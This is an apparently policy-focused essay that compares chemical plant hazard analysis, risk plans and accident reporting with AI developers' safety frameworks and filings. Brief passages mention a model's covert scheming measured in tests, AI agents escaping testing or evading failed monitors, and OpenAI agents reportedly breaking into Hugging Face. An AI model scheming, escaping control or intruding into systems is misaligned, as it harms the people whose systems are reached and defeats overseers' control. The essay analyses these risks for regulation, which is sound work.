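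| More flow | The valve opens too far | Pressure rises until the reactor bursts | Alarm and operator; relief valve |
| Less flow | Something partly blocks the pipe | Other ingredients build up unreacted | Flow meter |
| Reverse flow | The reactor's pressure exceeds the storage vessel's | Liquid runs back into the chlorine and reacts there | Non-return valve |

The team does the same for temperature, pressure and so on, then moves to the next pipe. This is slow and rather dull, but it makes people consider cases they would otherwise skip, such as reverse flow in a pipe that nobody designed to run backwards.

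The entries also need detail. Miller and Lakhani complain that many analyses stop at "potential overpressurization". A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure may only bulge, while one at 3.5 times will almost certainly rupture. A later reader cannot judge the safeguards without knowing which of these the team had in mind.

Many companies go a step further than the standard and estimate whether the safeguards are enough, by counting layers of protection. Engineers who compare hundreds of risks often round each probability to the nearest power of ten, as the former refinery engineer explains in the essay that MIRI published. Take the "more flow" case, with illustrative numbers:

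- The valve opens too far 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
- The relief valve fails 1 time in 100 when needed.
- The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10.

The reactor bursts only if all three go wrong:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year

That is once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, it needs another tenfold reduction, which it could get from an automatic shutdown that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

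Targets differ greatly between industries. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to the same essay. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the limit for a failure that would prevent a safe landing is 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

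The multiplication is valid only if each layer fails independently of the others and of the original cause. Suppose the valve opened too far because a pressure sensor was reading low, and the operator's alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm stays silent, so the operator doesn't respond. Only the relief valve is left to protect the reactor, which bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, ten times as often as the company believes. An automatic shutdown that relied on the same sensor would not lower this figure.

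A layer can also fail without anyone noticing. Some plants put a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to burst at a set pressure, in front of a relief valve. Miller and Lakhani describe how a pinhole leak in the disk lets gas build up between the disk and the valve. The disk then may not burst when it should, and the team can put little trust in the relief valve's 1 in 100 figure, even though every item on the drawing is still in place. A relief valve that works can still cause harm where it discharges. If it vents chlorine beside a walkway, it protects the reactor but poisons the people there, so the team should study the discharge point as a separate hazard.

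### How chemical analyses go wrong

These studies are still unreliable, despite companies' experience with them. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) drew on the Chemical Safety Board's investigations and found that companies still misapplied the techniques, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) estimated that most analyses covered less than 10% of the hazards of starting up a plant, shutting it down and maintaining it while it runs. Fewer than about 30% dealt with damage such as corrosion, which would include thinning walls like those of the Longview tank. Tew and Bridges are both consultants, so they have some interest in finding other people's analyses inadequate, but even if their estimates are wrong by a factor of three, the gaps are large.

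One reason teams miss scenarios is that they dismiss any accident that would need two separate things to fail at once, a habit engineers call "double jeopardy". Miller and Lakhani reply that catastrophes rarely have a single cause, and the worked example supports them. The reactor bursts only after three failures, so a team with this habit would have dismissed the accident, yet its estimated rate is ten times the company's target. Miller and Lakhani suggest assuming instead that the accident happens, then asking what would detect it and limit the harm.

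A team can meet the five-year deadline for renewing the analysis by copying the last study and changing the date, and poor records make the copy look plausible. Miller and Lakhani find that analyses often lack the documents for changes made since the previous study. Teams also discuss past incidents without writing the discussion down, so the next team can't learn from it.

Companies also fail to act on some findings. Some recommendations are too vague to carry out, and companies often decline others without citing any of the four accepted grounds. Failing to act may be the most serious failing, because the company already knows about the hazard. Longview's managers, for example, had their contractor's report on the tank for ten months.

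### What AI developers do instead

Most leading AI developers organise their safety work around capability thresholds. A company names a few severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and decides what level of skill would be dangerous. It then tests each model for that skill. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and tighter security, or holds the model back.

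*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared twelve companies' published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, all twelve described safeguards for released models, and eight set conditions for halting development. The law has largely adopted this approach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain their thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

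A capability threshold is more like the quantity of chlorine that brings a plant under the rules than a study of how the chlorine might escape. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism, that thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and often leave out the circumstances that make harm more or less likely. Developers usually do think through some routes to disaster before setting their thresholds, such as a novice using a model to make a known pathogen, but they seem to do this informally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that company frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards.

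An older study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), suggests why. It was based on interviews with eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems. Formal hazard analysis was done mainly in regulated industries. Elsewhere it seemed too slow, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards in case the knowledge made them liable. One team left a designer out of its safety discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". OSHA's rule on teams works against this sort of exclusion. The study was small and was not about frontier developers, but the worry about liability is realistic, since Washington State used Longview's own inspection reports against the company.

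Critics also want to know how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, which engineers call residual risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They found that no framework stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described how to estimate it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later replaced the versions reviewed, but in December 2025 the refinery engineer still knew of no major developer that had published a concrete estimate. MIRI, which published both pieces, is not neutral, but a developer could easily answer the complaint by publishing one.

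The chemical rules would not force a company to do so, and the engineer concedes that most companies keep their risk estimates private. The case for demanding more from AI developers is that the possible harm is large and could reach people who never agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it. The EU Code goes part of the way by calling for risk estimates, but a company may express them in words such as "moderate".

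The Code also asks companies to leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit it. They also worry about companies that measure only the extra risk a model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. A chemical plant could not justify a weak tank by showing that it was only slightly weaker than a neighbouring plant's. If every company compares its model with the last release, total risk can climb steadily even though each increase looks small.

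### Systems analysis and safety cases

Researchers have tried to bring two more systematic methods to frontier AI. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and software. For each instruction that a controller can give, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

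- does not give it
- gives it wrongly
- gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- keeps it up for too long or stops too soon

The last stage is to work out why each of these might happen. The questions are much like HAZOP's guide words but apply to decisions instead of flows.

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a model for its own research while staff and other software oversee it. The exercise started from a list of 18 hazards, concentrated on one and examined four unsafe actions in detail. In one of them, which no test of the model would have revealed, staff detect a serious problem but delay shutting the model down because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

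The analysis found causes that were not explicit in an earlier safety argument for the same scenario. However, that argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study also did not examine a real company's system. It shows that STPA can produce specific and believable findings about AI, but it can't show that the findings would prevent accidents.

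Hazard analysis may take little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the outset. Mylius recommends that developers start with one or two people and one threat, and that they state in their safety frameworks which method of hazard analysis they use. Stating the method would take almost no work, and legislators could add it to SB 53's list of what a framework must contain.

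A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. OSHA's standard doesn't require American chemical plants to write one, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main criticism is that AI developers tend to start the safety case once the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they write, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development as well as on a successful test flight. An AI developer would similarly have to explain its choice of training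 data and methods.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork approving a decision someone has already made. To guard against this, they recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the action that should address it. A named person or body would decide whether to accept any remaining risk. Their own example is a safety case for the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe through weapons or through deceiving its developers, using evidence from development, release and later monitoring.

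Ziosi and colleagues doubt safety cases for a different reason. Engineers designed them for mature technologies, and a persuasive argument about known risks may create false confidence about unknown ones. If they are right, doing safety cases more thoroughly will help less than Feakins and colleagues hope. The hazard log is easier to defend, because a developer can keep one without claiming that the whole system is safe. It is also closest to what OSHA already requires.

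### Guide words for a biology filter

HAZOP's guide words can be tried on an ordinary AI safeguard. Suppose a developer runs a filter, a separate program that checks biology requests and blocks dangerous ones. The intended "flow" is that every such request passes through the filter and the dangerous ones stop there. A team might record the following:

- **No filtering.** The company launches a new product and nobody connects the filter to it. *Action: no launch until a named engineer has confirmed that the filter is running.*
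- **More filtering.** The filter starts refusing students' coursework and doctors' questions. Complaints pile up, and a manager loosens it for everyone. *Action: decide in advance who may loosen it, and on what evidence.*
- **Less filtering.** The company updates the model, and the filter, which engineers tuned to the old one, now catches a smaller share of dangerous requests. *Action: repeat the filter's tests before every update.*
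- **Reverse flow.** The company stores the blocked conversations, and another team later uses them to train a new model. *Action: keep the store out of all training data.*

These faults concern the company around the model, so a test of the model's knowledge of biology would not find them. A team could find them in an afternoon without estimating any probabilities. The person who runs the filter would be more useful on that team than another researcher, for the same reason that a chemical team needs an operator.

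### Whether the method survives without the numbers

The main objection to copying process hazard analysis for AI is that the method depends on failure records. Engineers have these for relief valves, but many AI safeguards are too new to have any. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, on a training method that cut a model's scheming, or covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That matches the tenfold reduction the reactor needed, but it was measured in tests, while a valve's failure rate comes from valves in service. Nobody knows how well test results predict what a model will do elsewhere.

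Hazard analysis for AI models also lacks the physics that lets an engineer calculate roughly when a steel vessel will burst. No comparable formula gives the level of biological skill at which a model leads to an attack, since that level depends on who uses the model and what else they have.

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. A developer may train the model and its filter on similar examples, so that both miss the same things. Misuse also differs from a stuck valve because someone who wants a dangerous answer may try again after a refusal and look for weaknesses in the safeguards. The chance of failure then changes from one attempt to the next, so multiplying fixed probabilities would give a precise but poorly supported answer.

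Defenders can reply that chemical plants may also do without a numerical risk estimate, since OSHA accepts a qualitative evaluation. The standard requires plants to record each finding, decide what to do about it and finish by a set date. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are scarce and the harm could be severe. Numerical estimates may improve with time. Ziosi and colleagues describe researchers who built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks by splitting each attack into steps and estimating the effect of AI on each.

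The reply refutes the claim that hazard analysis is useless for AI, but it leaves out one difference. A chemical team that works without numbers can still rely on known physics. It knows that a larger relief valve will release more gas, so it can close the finding with some confidence. An AI team might retrain a model to fix a fault and mark the finding as closed when the fault remains. For AI, closing a finding should therefore require a new test, preferably by someone who did not design the fix.

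Overlooked scenarios would also be a bigger problem for AI developers than for chemical plants. If chemical engineers still overlook most start-up hazards after decades of practice, AI teams will miss more, so a finished analysis should never count as proof that a model is safe. It is better suited to showing what a developer knew and when. That record could trigger a narrow general duty to act on known hazards, which gives staff a reason to write vaguely even if the analysis is compulsory.

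SB 53 leaves the method, the team and the timetable to the developer. Legislators could copy rules for all three almost directly from OSHA's standard, requiring a named method, a team that includes people who run the safeguards, and a written date for resolving each finding. They could also require developers to conduct a review before specified changes and keep the records for as long as the model is in use. Legislators should wait to set a numerical risk target until developers have good enough failure data to calculate the risk.

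## Filing the plan and deciding who may read it

A chemical company keeps its own process hazard analysis. OSHA's standard requires no routine filing, but its inspectors can demand the analysis when they visit. EPA receives only the risk management plan, which gives the date of the latest analysis, the method the team used and the main hazards it found, but omits the team's reasoning and recommendations. The roughly 12,000 plans that EPA holds therefore show which plants could release toxic gas into a nearby town, but give little information about how likely each plant is to do so.

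### What goes into the plan

A company files the plan electronically, and most of it consists of dates, numbers and ticked boxes. After a short summary and the plant's registration details, the main parts are:

- how far a worst-case release would reach and, for plants in Programs 2 and 3, how far some more likely "alternative" releases would reach
- every serious accident in the past five years
- prevention data, such as the date of the hazard analysis, the controls and alarms in use, and the dates of the latest training review and audit
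- arrangements for an emergency, including whether the plant's own staff would tackle a release or leave it to local responders
- a signed certification that the information is true, accurate and complete, to the best of the signer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry

The accident history is more informative than the rest of the plan. According to Hall and Johnson's *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling* (2020), a company's record of each accident must include the harm on and off the site, the event that started the accident, the factors that contributed to it and any changes the company made afterwards.

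The company must renew the plan every five years, and update it sooner if it starts to hold a new listed chemical above the threshold. It has six months to revise the plan after a change that requires a new hazard analysis or moves a process into another Program, and six months to add a serious accident to the plan's accident history. This timetable would be far too slow for AI, where a developer may release several generations of models in five years.

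A company can keep trade secrets out of the public version of its plan. It must justify its secrecy claim when it files and give EPA both the full text and a copy with the secret parts removed. It can't claim secrecy for its accident history.

### The worst-case release

EPA defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity from a single vessel or pipe that gives the greatest distance to an "endpoint". The endpoint is the level of gas, heat or blast below which a short exposure is unlikely to cause serious injury. For chlorine it is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about 3 parts per million.

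The rule also fixes most of the conditions. A company that stores a toxic gas must assume that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes, in a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keeps the cloud concentrated. According to *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a guide from South Carolina's environmental department (SCDHEC), the company may take into account only passive safeguards and administrative controls, not alarms, automatic shut-off valves or alert operators. A passive safeguard, such as a wall around a tank, works without power or people. An administrative control might be a written limit on how full the tank may be.

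For flammable substances, the company assumes that everything in the vessel turns to vapour and explodes. EPA's *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999) gives the formula for the distance at which the blast falls to 1 pound per square inch (psi), enough to shatter windows and damage houses badly:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × Hc / Htnt)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres and W is the weight of the substance in kilograms. Hc is the energy released by burning a kilogram of the substance, and Htnt is the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The 0.1 is the share of the vapour assumed to take part in the explosion, and 17 is a constant for damage at 1 psi.

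Suppose a chemical plant keeps 50,000 kg of propane in one tank as a raw material. (Propane that a company burns as fuel is exempt.) Burning propane releases 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram, compared with 4,680 for TNT.

0.1 × 50,000 × 46,333 / 4,680 ≈ 49,500

The cube root of 49,500 is about 36.7, and 17 × 36.7 gives about 620 metres. The company then estimates how many people live within that distance and notes any schools, hospitals or parks there.

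Because the distance depends on the cube root of the stock, it changes proportionally less than the stock does. If the company halves the propane in the tank, the distance falls by only about a fifth, to 495 metres, although the area inside the circle shrinks by more than a third. For the same reason, if EPA's one-tenth assumption were half the true figure, the true distance would be only about a quarter greater.

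The calculation ignores probability, so a new tank and a badly corroded one give the same result if they hold the same amount. EPA fixed the scenario to simplify the analysis and to give everyone a common basis for comparison. Another good reason to leave probability out is that the company would supply the estimate. A company that put the chance of a rupture at one in a million a year could dismiss the scenario, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. As in the earlier reactor example, one shared sensor can make such an estimate ten times too low. Fire chiefs also need to know how far to evacuate people, however unlikely the accident is.

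The worst-case scenario is a poor guide to the accidents a town will probably face. The alternative release scenarios partly make up for this, because in them the company chooses a more plausible failure, such as a split hose, assumes more ordinary weather and may take its alarms and shut-off valves into account.

The plan also leaves out most of the company's calculations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Offsite consequence analysis*, a Program 2 or 3 plant files one worst case for all its toxic substances and one for all its flammable ones. It files more only if another release would threaten different members of the public. EPA notes that the company may have to analyse every covered process to find out which one to report. The worst case involves only a single vessel, so a real accident could be worse if an explosion spread from tank to tank.

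### From the internet to the reading room

In 1990 Congress said that the public should be able to see the plans, except for trade secrets. EPA intended to put them on the internet, including the worst-case scenarios, when the first ones were due in June 1999. The FBI and other security agencies objected because they feared that a terrorist anywhere in the world could use the database to rank American plants by the number of people an attack would kill.

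That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted public access to data on worst-case and alternative releases and asked for two studies. The Department of Justice found in April 2000 that criminals looking for a target would find a collection of such data useful, even if each item was already public. EPA's study found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. Both findings can be true, and the government compromised by putting paper copies of the data in federal reading rooms.

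Those reading rooms still operate. Visitors can take notes but can't make copies. They may look up any plant whose danger zone reaches the district where they live or work, and a limited number of plants elsewhere in the country. EPA concedes that even large states have few rooms and that most are far from the plants. Residents can also type an address into an EPA website to learn whether a release could reach it, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*.

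The 1999 law does not restrict the rest of the plan, such as the accident history, but for many years EPA limited access to the whole database. Most later disputes concern this unrestricted part. EPA's 2017 rule would have made plants answer requests for chemical hazard information from any member of the public within 45 days. EPA withdrew that duty in 2019 on security grounds. Its 2024 rule restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers about 90% of toxic worst cases. Plants have until May 2027 to comply.

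EPA also launched a Public Data Tool in March 2024, which put most of the unrestricted data online with a map. It removed the tool in April 2025, after industry groups asked it to. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* reported that the page disappeared late on a Friday. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argued that online access "will save lives". Later that year the coalition published its own map of covered plants and nearby schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*.

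### What the 2026 proposal would change

The February 2026 proposal would restore the tool and write it into the rule. The public could see the names of each plant's regulated chemicals, its safety data sheets, accident history and emergency contacts, and the dates of its emergency exercises. But the tool would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name.

In exchange, plants would no longer have to answer requests from neighbours, provide information in other languages or disclose which safety recommendations they had declined. EPA put the cost of the 2024 disclosure duties at $12.8 million a year. It also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently, while admitting that this might violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people repeatedly request.

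The rule was still a proposal in late September 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

EPA suggests that residents who want more detail ask their local emergency planning committee, but not every area has an active one. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, about a third of the total. Residents searching by county would also miss a plant just across the county line if they didn't know its name.

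### Security and the neighbours

The security argument has some merit. A single database saves an attacker months of work, and the Department of Justice's point about collecting scattered facts applies even if none of the facts is secret.

There is little evidence that disclosure has caused harm, though. EPA cites a 2021 study that found 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical sites, and no terrorist attack on a North American plant since the 1970s. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking disclosure to crime. But these findings don't prove that open access would be safe, because the most sensitive data were restricted to reading rooms for much of that period and the online tool lasted only about a year.

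Accidents, by contrast, are common. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the proposal, counts more than 2,800 reported at covered plants since 2004, with 113 deaths and about 764,000 people told to evacuate or stay indoors. Many of the dead were presumably workers, who would gain more from reading the hazard analysis itself than from a public website. The stronger argument for disclosure is that it could help the people told to evacuate or stay indoors. EPA cites a 2025 review that found teaching people about an emergency beforehand improved their knowledge and their intention to act, although intentions only roughly predict what people do in a real emergency.

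The case for publishing the unrestricted data is much stronger than the case for hiding it. The case for publishing the worst-case distances is less clear, but keeping them secret protects less than it appears to, because EPA publishes its formula and anyone who learns how much propane a plant stores can work out the distance in a minute. The reading rooms mainly stop people from collecting thousands of distances at once. A rule could achieve much the same by putting the distances online but letting residents look up only the plants near them.

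### Safety reports in Britain and the EU

The EU's Seveso III Directive requires sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances to submit a safety report that contains far more than a summary. The directive is named after an Italian town that a factory contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Britain has kept very similar duties in its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH).

The company must show in the report that it has identified how a major accident could happen and taken the necessary measures to prevent one. The report describes each scenario and either its probability or the conditions in which it could occur. The company must submit the report before a new site begins operating and review it at least every five years.

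The authority must then examine the report and tell the company its conclusions. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, it must prohibit the site from operating. In Britain the company pays for the authority's time. The public can ask to see the report, but the authority may withhold parts for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality.

This is much closer to the popular picture of "hazard-analysis filing" than anything in American federal law. But the authority needs enough specialists to question a company's engineers, which is easier in Britain, with a few hundred such sites, than it would be for EPA, with 12,000. A company that chooses its own scenarios can also overlook one. Before December 2005, British operators and planners generally treated a large fire as the worst credible accident at a petrol depot. That month, petrol vapour caused a huge open-air explosion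 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. Under a prescribed worst case, crude as it is, a company can't dismiss an explosion as not credible.

### What AI developers file

Under California's SB 53, most information goes directly to the public. A large developer must review its published safety framework at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessment and describing how far outside evaluators were involved.

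A developer must send the Office of Emergency Services its confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports, but not to evaluate the summaries or reply to them. Internal use led to the Hugging Face breach, so the state may have had relevant summaries from OpenAI beforehand, but the public can't use the records law to find out.

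SB 53 also treats trade secrets differently from EPA's rule. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. EPA automatically gets the full text of a chemical plan, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give the state the original, so officials may see only what the public sees.

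The model report under the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a Seveso safety report. A company that has signed the Code normally gives it to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report covers:

- what the model is and how it behaves
- how the company assessed the risks, and what it found
- the safeguards it uses
- why it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement
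- outside evaluators' findings, where there are any

The company sends the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It publishes a shorter version only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

Developers that follow the Code must argue that their model is acceptably safe, which EPA has never asked of a chemical plant. But a company can release its model before the AI Office finishes examining the report, whereas a British regulator must give its conclusions before a new chemical site starts up.

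### The missing parts

AI filings contain more about methods than a chemical plan does, but they lack several of its simplest parts.

| Part of the chemical plan | California | EU, under the Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Provider notifies the Commission |
| Prescribed worst case | None | None |
| Alternative releases | None prescribed | Provider writes its own risk scenarios |
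| Five-year accident history | None | None |
| Prevention data | Framework; reports on new models | Framework; model report |
| Emergency response | Developer's own procedures | Developer's own procedures |
| Signed certification | None | None |

New York's and Illinois's laws resemble California's and have the same two main gaps. They don't prescribe a worst-case scenario or require a running accident history. New York does have a register of large developers. Illinois's yearly audit, which starts in 2028, should be a better check than an executive's signature.

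An accident history would be the easiest missing piece to add. A chemical plant's neighbours can find out how often that plant has had a serious accident. AI developers already have to report certain incidents individually, but nobody has to compile them into a list that a customer or legislator could read. California's yearly summary will be anonymous, so it won't show whether one company had most of the incidents.

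A certification would also add almost no burden. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Requiring a named executive to vouch for the document after reasonable inquiry would go further, because it would give that executive a reason to ask the safety team what was left out.

Emergency planning is harder to copy. A chemical plant can agree with the fire service on who will close which road, but an AI developer may not know in advance whose computers an escaped agent will attack. The developer could still plan whom to call and who has the authority to shut the model down outside working hours.

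### Could a law prescribe a worst case for AI?

A chemical plant can use physics to calculate, from the amount of propane it stores, how far away an accident could cause harm. AI has no equivalent calculation, but a legislator could still set the assumptions and ask developers to report what follows from them.

This seems most practical for AI agents in test environments. The law could require a developer to assume that every active safeguard fails, including monitors and filters on the agent's commands, and to list every system the agent could then reach. Physical separation would still count as a safeguard, as a wall around a tank does under the chemical rules.

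Suppose an agent runs on a group of 40 machines, one of which can fetch software from the internet. A filter is supposed to limit that machine to approved sites. The worst case assumes the filter has failed, so the agent can reach any computer exposed to the internet. If the developer copies the software onto a disk beforehand and cuts the connection, the worst case shrinks to the 40 machines. An engineer could do this analysis now, without any theory of the model's goals. A developer would also have a reason to disconnect its riskiest tests, much as a chemical company has to keep less propane in one tank. Tests with no outside connection could qualify for lighter duties, like those of a Program 1 plant.

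A second prescribed case could be theft. The developer would assume that a criminal group had a complete copy of the model and had trained away its refusals. An outside laboratory would measure how much the altered model helped people with a set level of training, in a set time, at a harmless task that resembles making a pathogen. Regulators could compare the results across companies, which is difficult now because companies choose their own tests.

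These results would still be less reliable than a blast radius. EPA's radius calculation takes a cube root, which shrinks the error when the agency's assumptions are wrong by a factor of two. An AI estimate could magnify errors instead, because a small gain in skill might turn a failed attempt into a working weapon. A developer should therefore file the measured result without converting it into a number of deaths.

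A more basic objection is that the true worst case for AI has no limit. People who expect a superhuman model to escape human control may think that every frontier developer should file the same answer, the death of everyone. That answer might be right, but it would not help a regulator tell one developer from another. A bounded scenario would help, but readers might mistake it for the worst that could happen. Plans filed under EPA's rule carry a smaller version of this risk when they call the loss of one tank a worst case. The form should therefore name the scenario plainly, as "theft of the model" or "escape from testing", and omit the words "worst case".

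### Which parts the public should see

AI details are more dangerous to publish than chemical ones in one respect, because a reader can use them more directly. Someone who learns where a chlorine tank stands still has to get to it and break it, but anyone can paste in a published prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. A hacker could likewise use a list of the systems that an agent could reach as a guide.

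Much of the case for telling the public about chemical hazards is that it helps people prepare. A family that knows a nearby plant stores chlorine can learn when to stay indoors. Most people have no equivalent precaution against a frontier model, though hospitals and power companies could use a warning to strengthen their systems. For everyone else, the better argument for disclosure is the one EPA made in 2000, that companies have fewer accidents when outsiders can see their records. Disclosure for this purpose requires names, dates and results that people can compare, but very little technical detail.

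Under a sensible split, the public would get the framework, the accident history under the developer's own name, the signed certification, and the results of the prescribed scenarios, reported in broad bands. The regulator would get the full hazard analysis, the detailed test results, and unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The model itself and the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards could stay with the company, where inspectors could examine them.

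Secrecy should also expire, because a flaw in a test environment stops being sensitive once the developer has fixed it, whereas a chemical tank may stand in the same place for 40 years. California could publish each internal-use summary after a year or two, unless the developer showed that a particular passage was still dangerous. Outsiders could then check whether a company had foreseen a later accident.

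Keeping the full reports in one office creates a target for hackers and spies, a risk similar to the one that worried the Justice Department. The chemical experience suggests limiting what the office collects and keeping the most sensitive items on the company's premises. It also suggests guarding against too much secrecy, because EPA restricted far more of its database than the 1999 law required.

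Finally, a regulator has to read the reports. EPA could hardly assess 12,000 hazard analyses as British regulators do, but an AI regulator would probably have far fewer to assess, since METR's comparison of safety policies covered only twelve companies. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could examine every major report and send the developer written conclusions. Neither California nor the EU requires its officials to do that before a model is released.

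## Reporting an accident and investigating it from inside

A chemical company must tell the Chemical Safety Board within hours about any accident that kills or badly injures someone or does major damage. Companies covered by OSHA's or EPA's prevention rules must also investigate their own accidents. They must do the same for near misses, which are events that could reasonably have become serious accidents.

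California's AI law does not require developers to investigate their own incidents. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Eight hours to tell the Board

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024), the owner or operator of a plant must report any accidental release that causes:

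- a death
- an injury or illness that puts someone in hospital as an inpatient
- an estimated $1 million or more in damage to tangible property, including loss of its use

The rule covers any substance that may cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, even if it is not on a list. The gaps in EPA's list therefore matter much less here than for prevention. The rule applies to releases into the air inside the plant as well as outside it.

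The company has eight hours from the release to report it. If it has already reported to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, it can send the Board the hotline's reference number within 30 minutes of that report. Otherwise it gives the time and place, a short description, the chemical involved and whether there was a fire, explosion, death, injury or evacuation. It gives the amount released and the number of casualties only if it knows them. It can correct the report for 30 days without penalty, and for another 60 if it explains the delay.

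The Board first proposed a four-hour deadline, then doubled it to eight hours after critical comments, according to AIHA's *CSB Approves Final Rule on Accidental Chemical Release Reporting* (2020). AIHA's *CSB Publishes Guidance on Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022) explains that the form should take no more than ten minutes and is meant to help the Board decide whether to investigate. The form can be short because the Board can send people to find out the rest. If the Board suspects that a company failed to report an accident, it refers the case to EPA, which can seek civil or criminal penalties.

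The Board issued this modest rule only after a lawsuit. For its first two decades, it relied largely on the news and on calls relayed by the National Response Center to learn of accidents. It asked for comments on a possible rule in 2009 but did not issue one. Environmental groups led by Air Alliance Houston sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave the Board a year to issue a rule. The Board published it in February 2020.

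California avoided this delay by writing the reporting duty into SB 53 itself. But only the legislature can widen the duty, and the state's yearly review of SB 53's definitions does not cover which incidents developers must report.

### The company's own investigation

OSHA's standard, as currently published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives a company 48 hours to begin investigating. The team must include someone who knows the process and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. Like the hazard analysis team, it is entitled to see trade secrets.

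The team's report must give the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, a description of what happened, the factors that contributed and any recommendations. The company must deal with the recommendations promptly and document what it did. It must also go through the report with every worker whose job is relevant to the findings, including contractors. OSHA says in its guidance that the investigation should focus on facts, not blame.

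The standard requires a report to list contributing factors but does not mention root causes. Suppose an operator ignores an alarm and chlorine escapes. A report that lists "operator did not respond to alarm" would arguably comply. A better investigator would ask why the operator ignored it, and might find that the alarm had sounded falsely 40 times that month and that a manager had twice put off the repair. That finding would lead the company to fix the alarm instead of just retraining the operator.

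The company must keep the report for five years. It must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process, and each new analysis must consider earlier incidents. A company that had a near miss in 2020 could throw away the report in 2025, even though the same equipment might run for another 30 years.

EPA imposes almost the same duty. eCFR's *Incident investigation* requires Program 2 plants to start investigating within 48 hours of an incident. The 2024 text for Program 3 plants, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), uses the words "near miss" and requires an investigation even if the accident destroyed the process or the company shut it down afterwards. Without that requirement, a company might argue that it had nothing left to fix.

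### Accidents that almost happened

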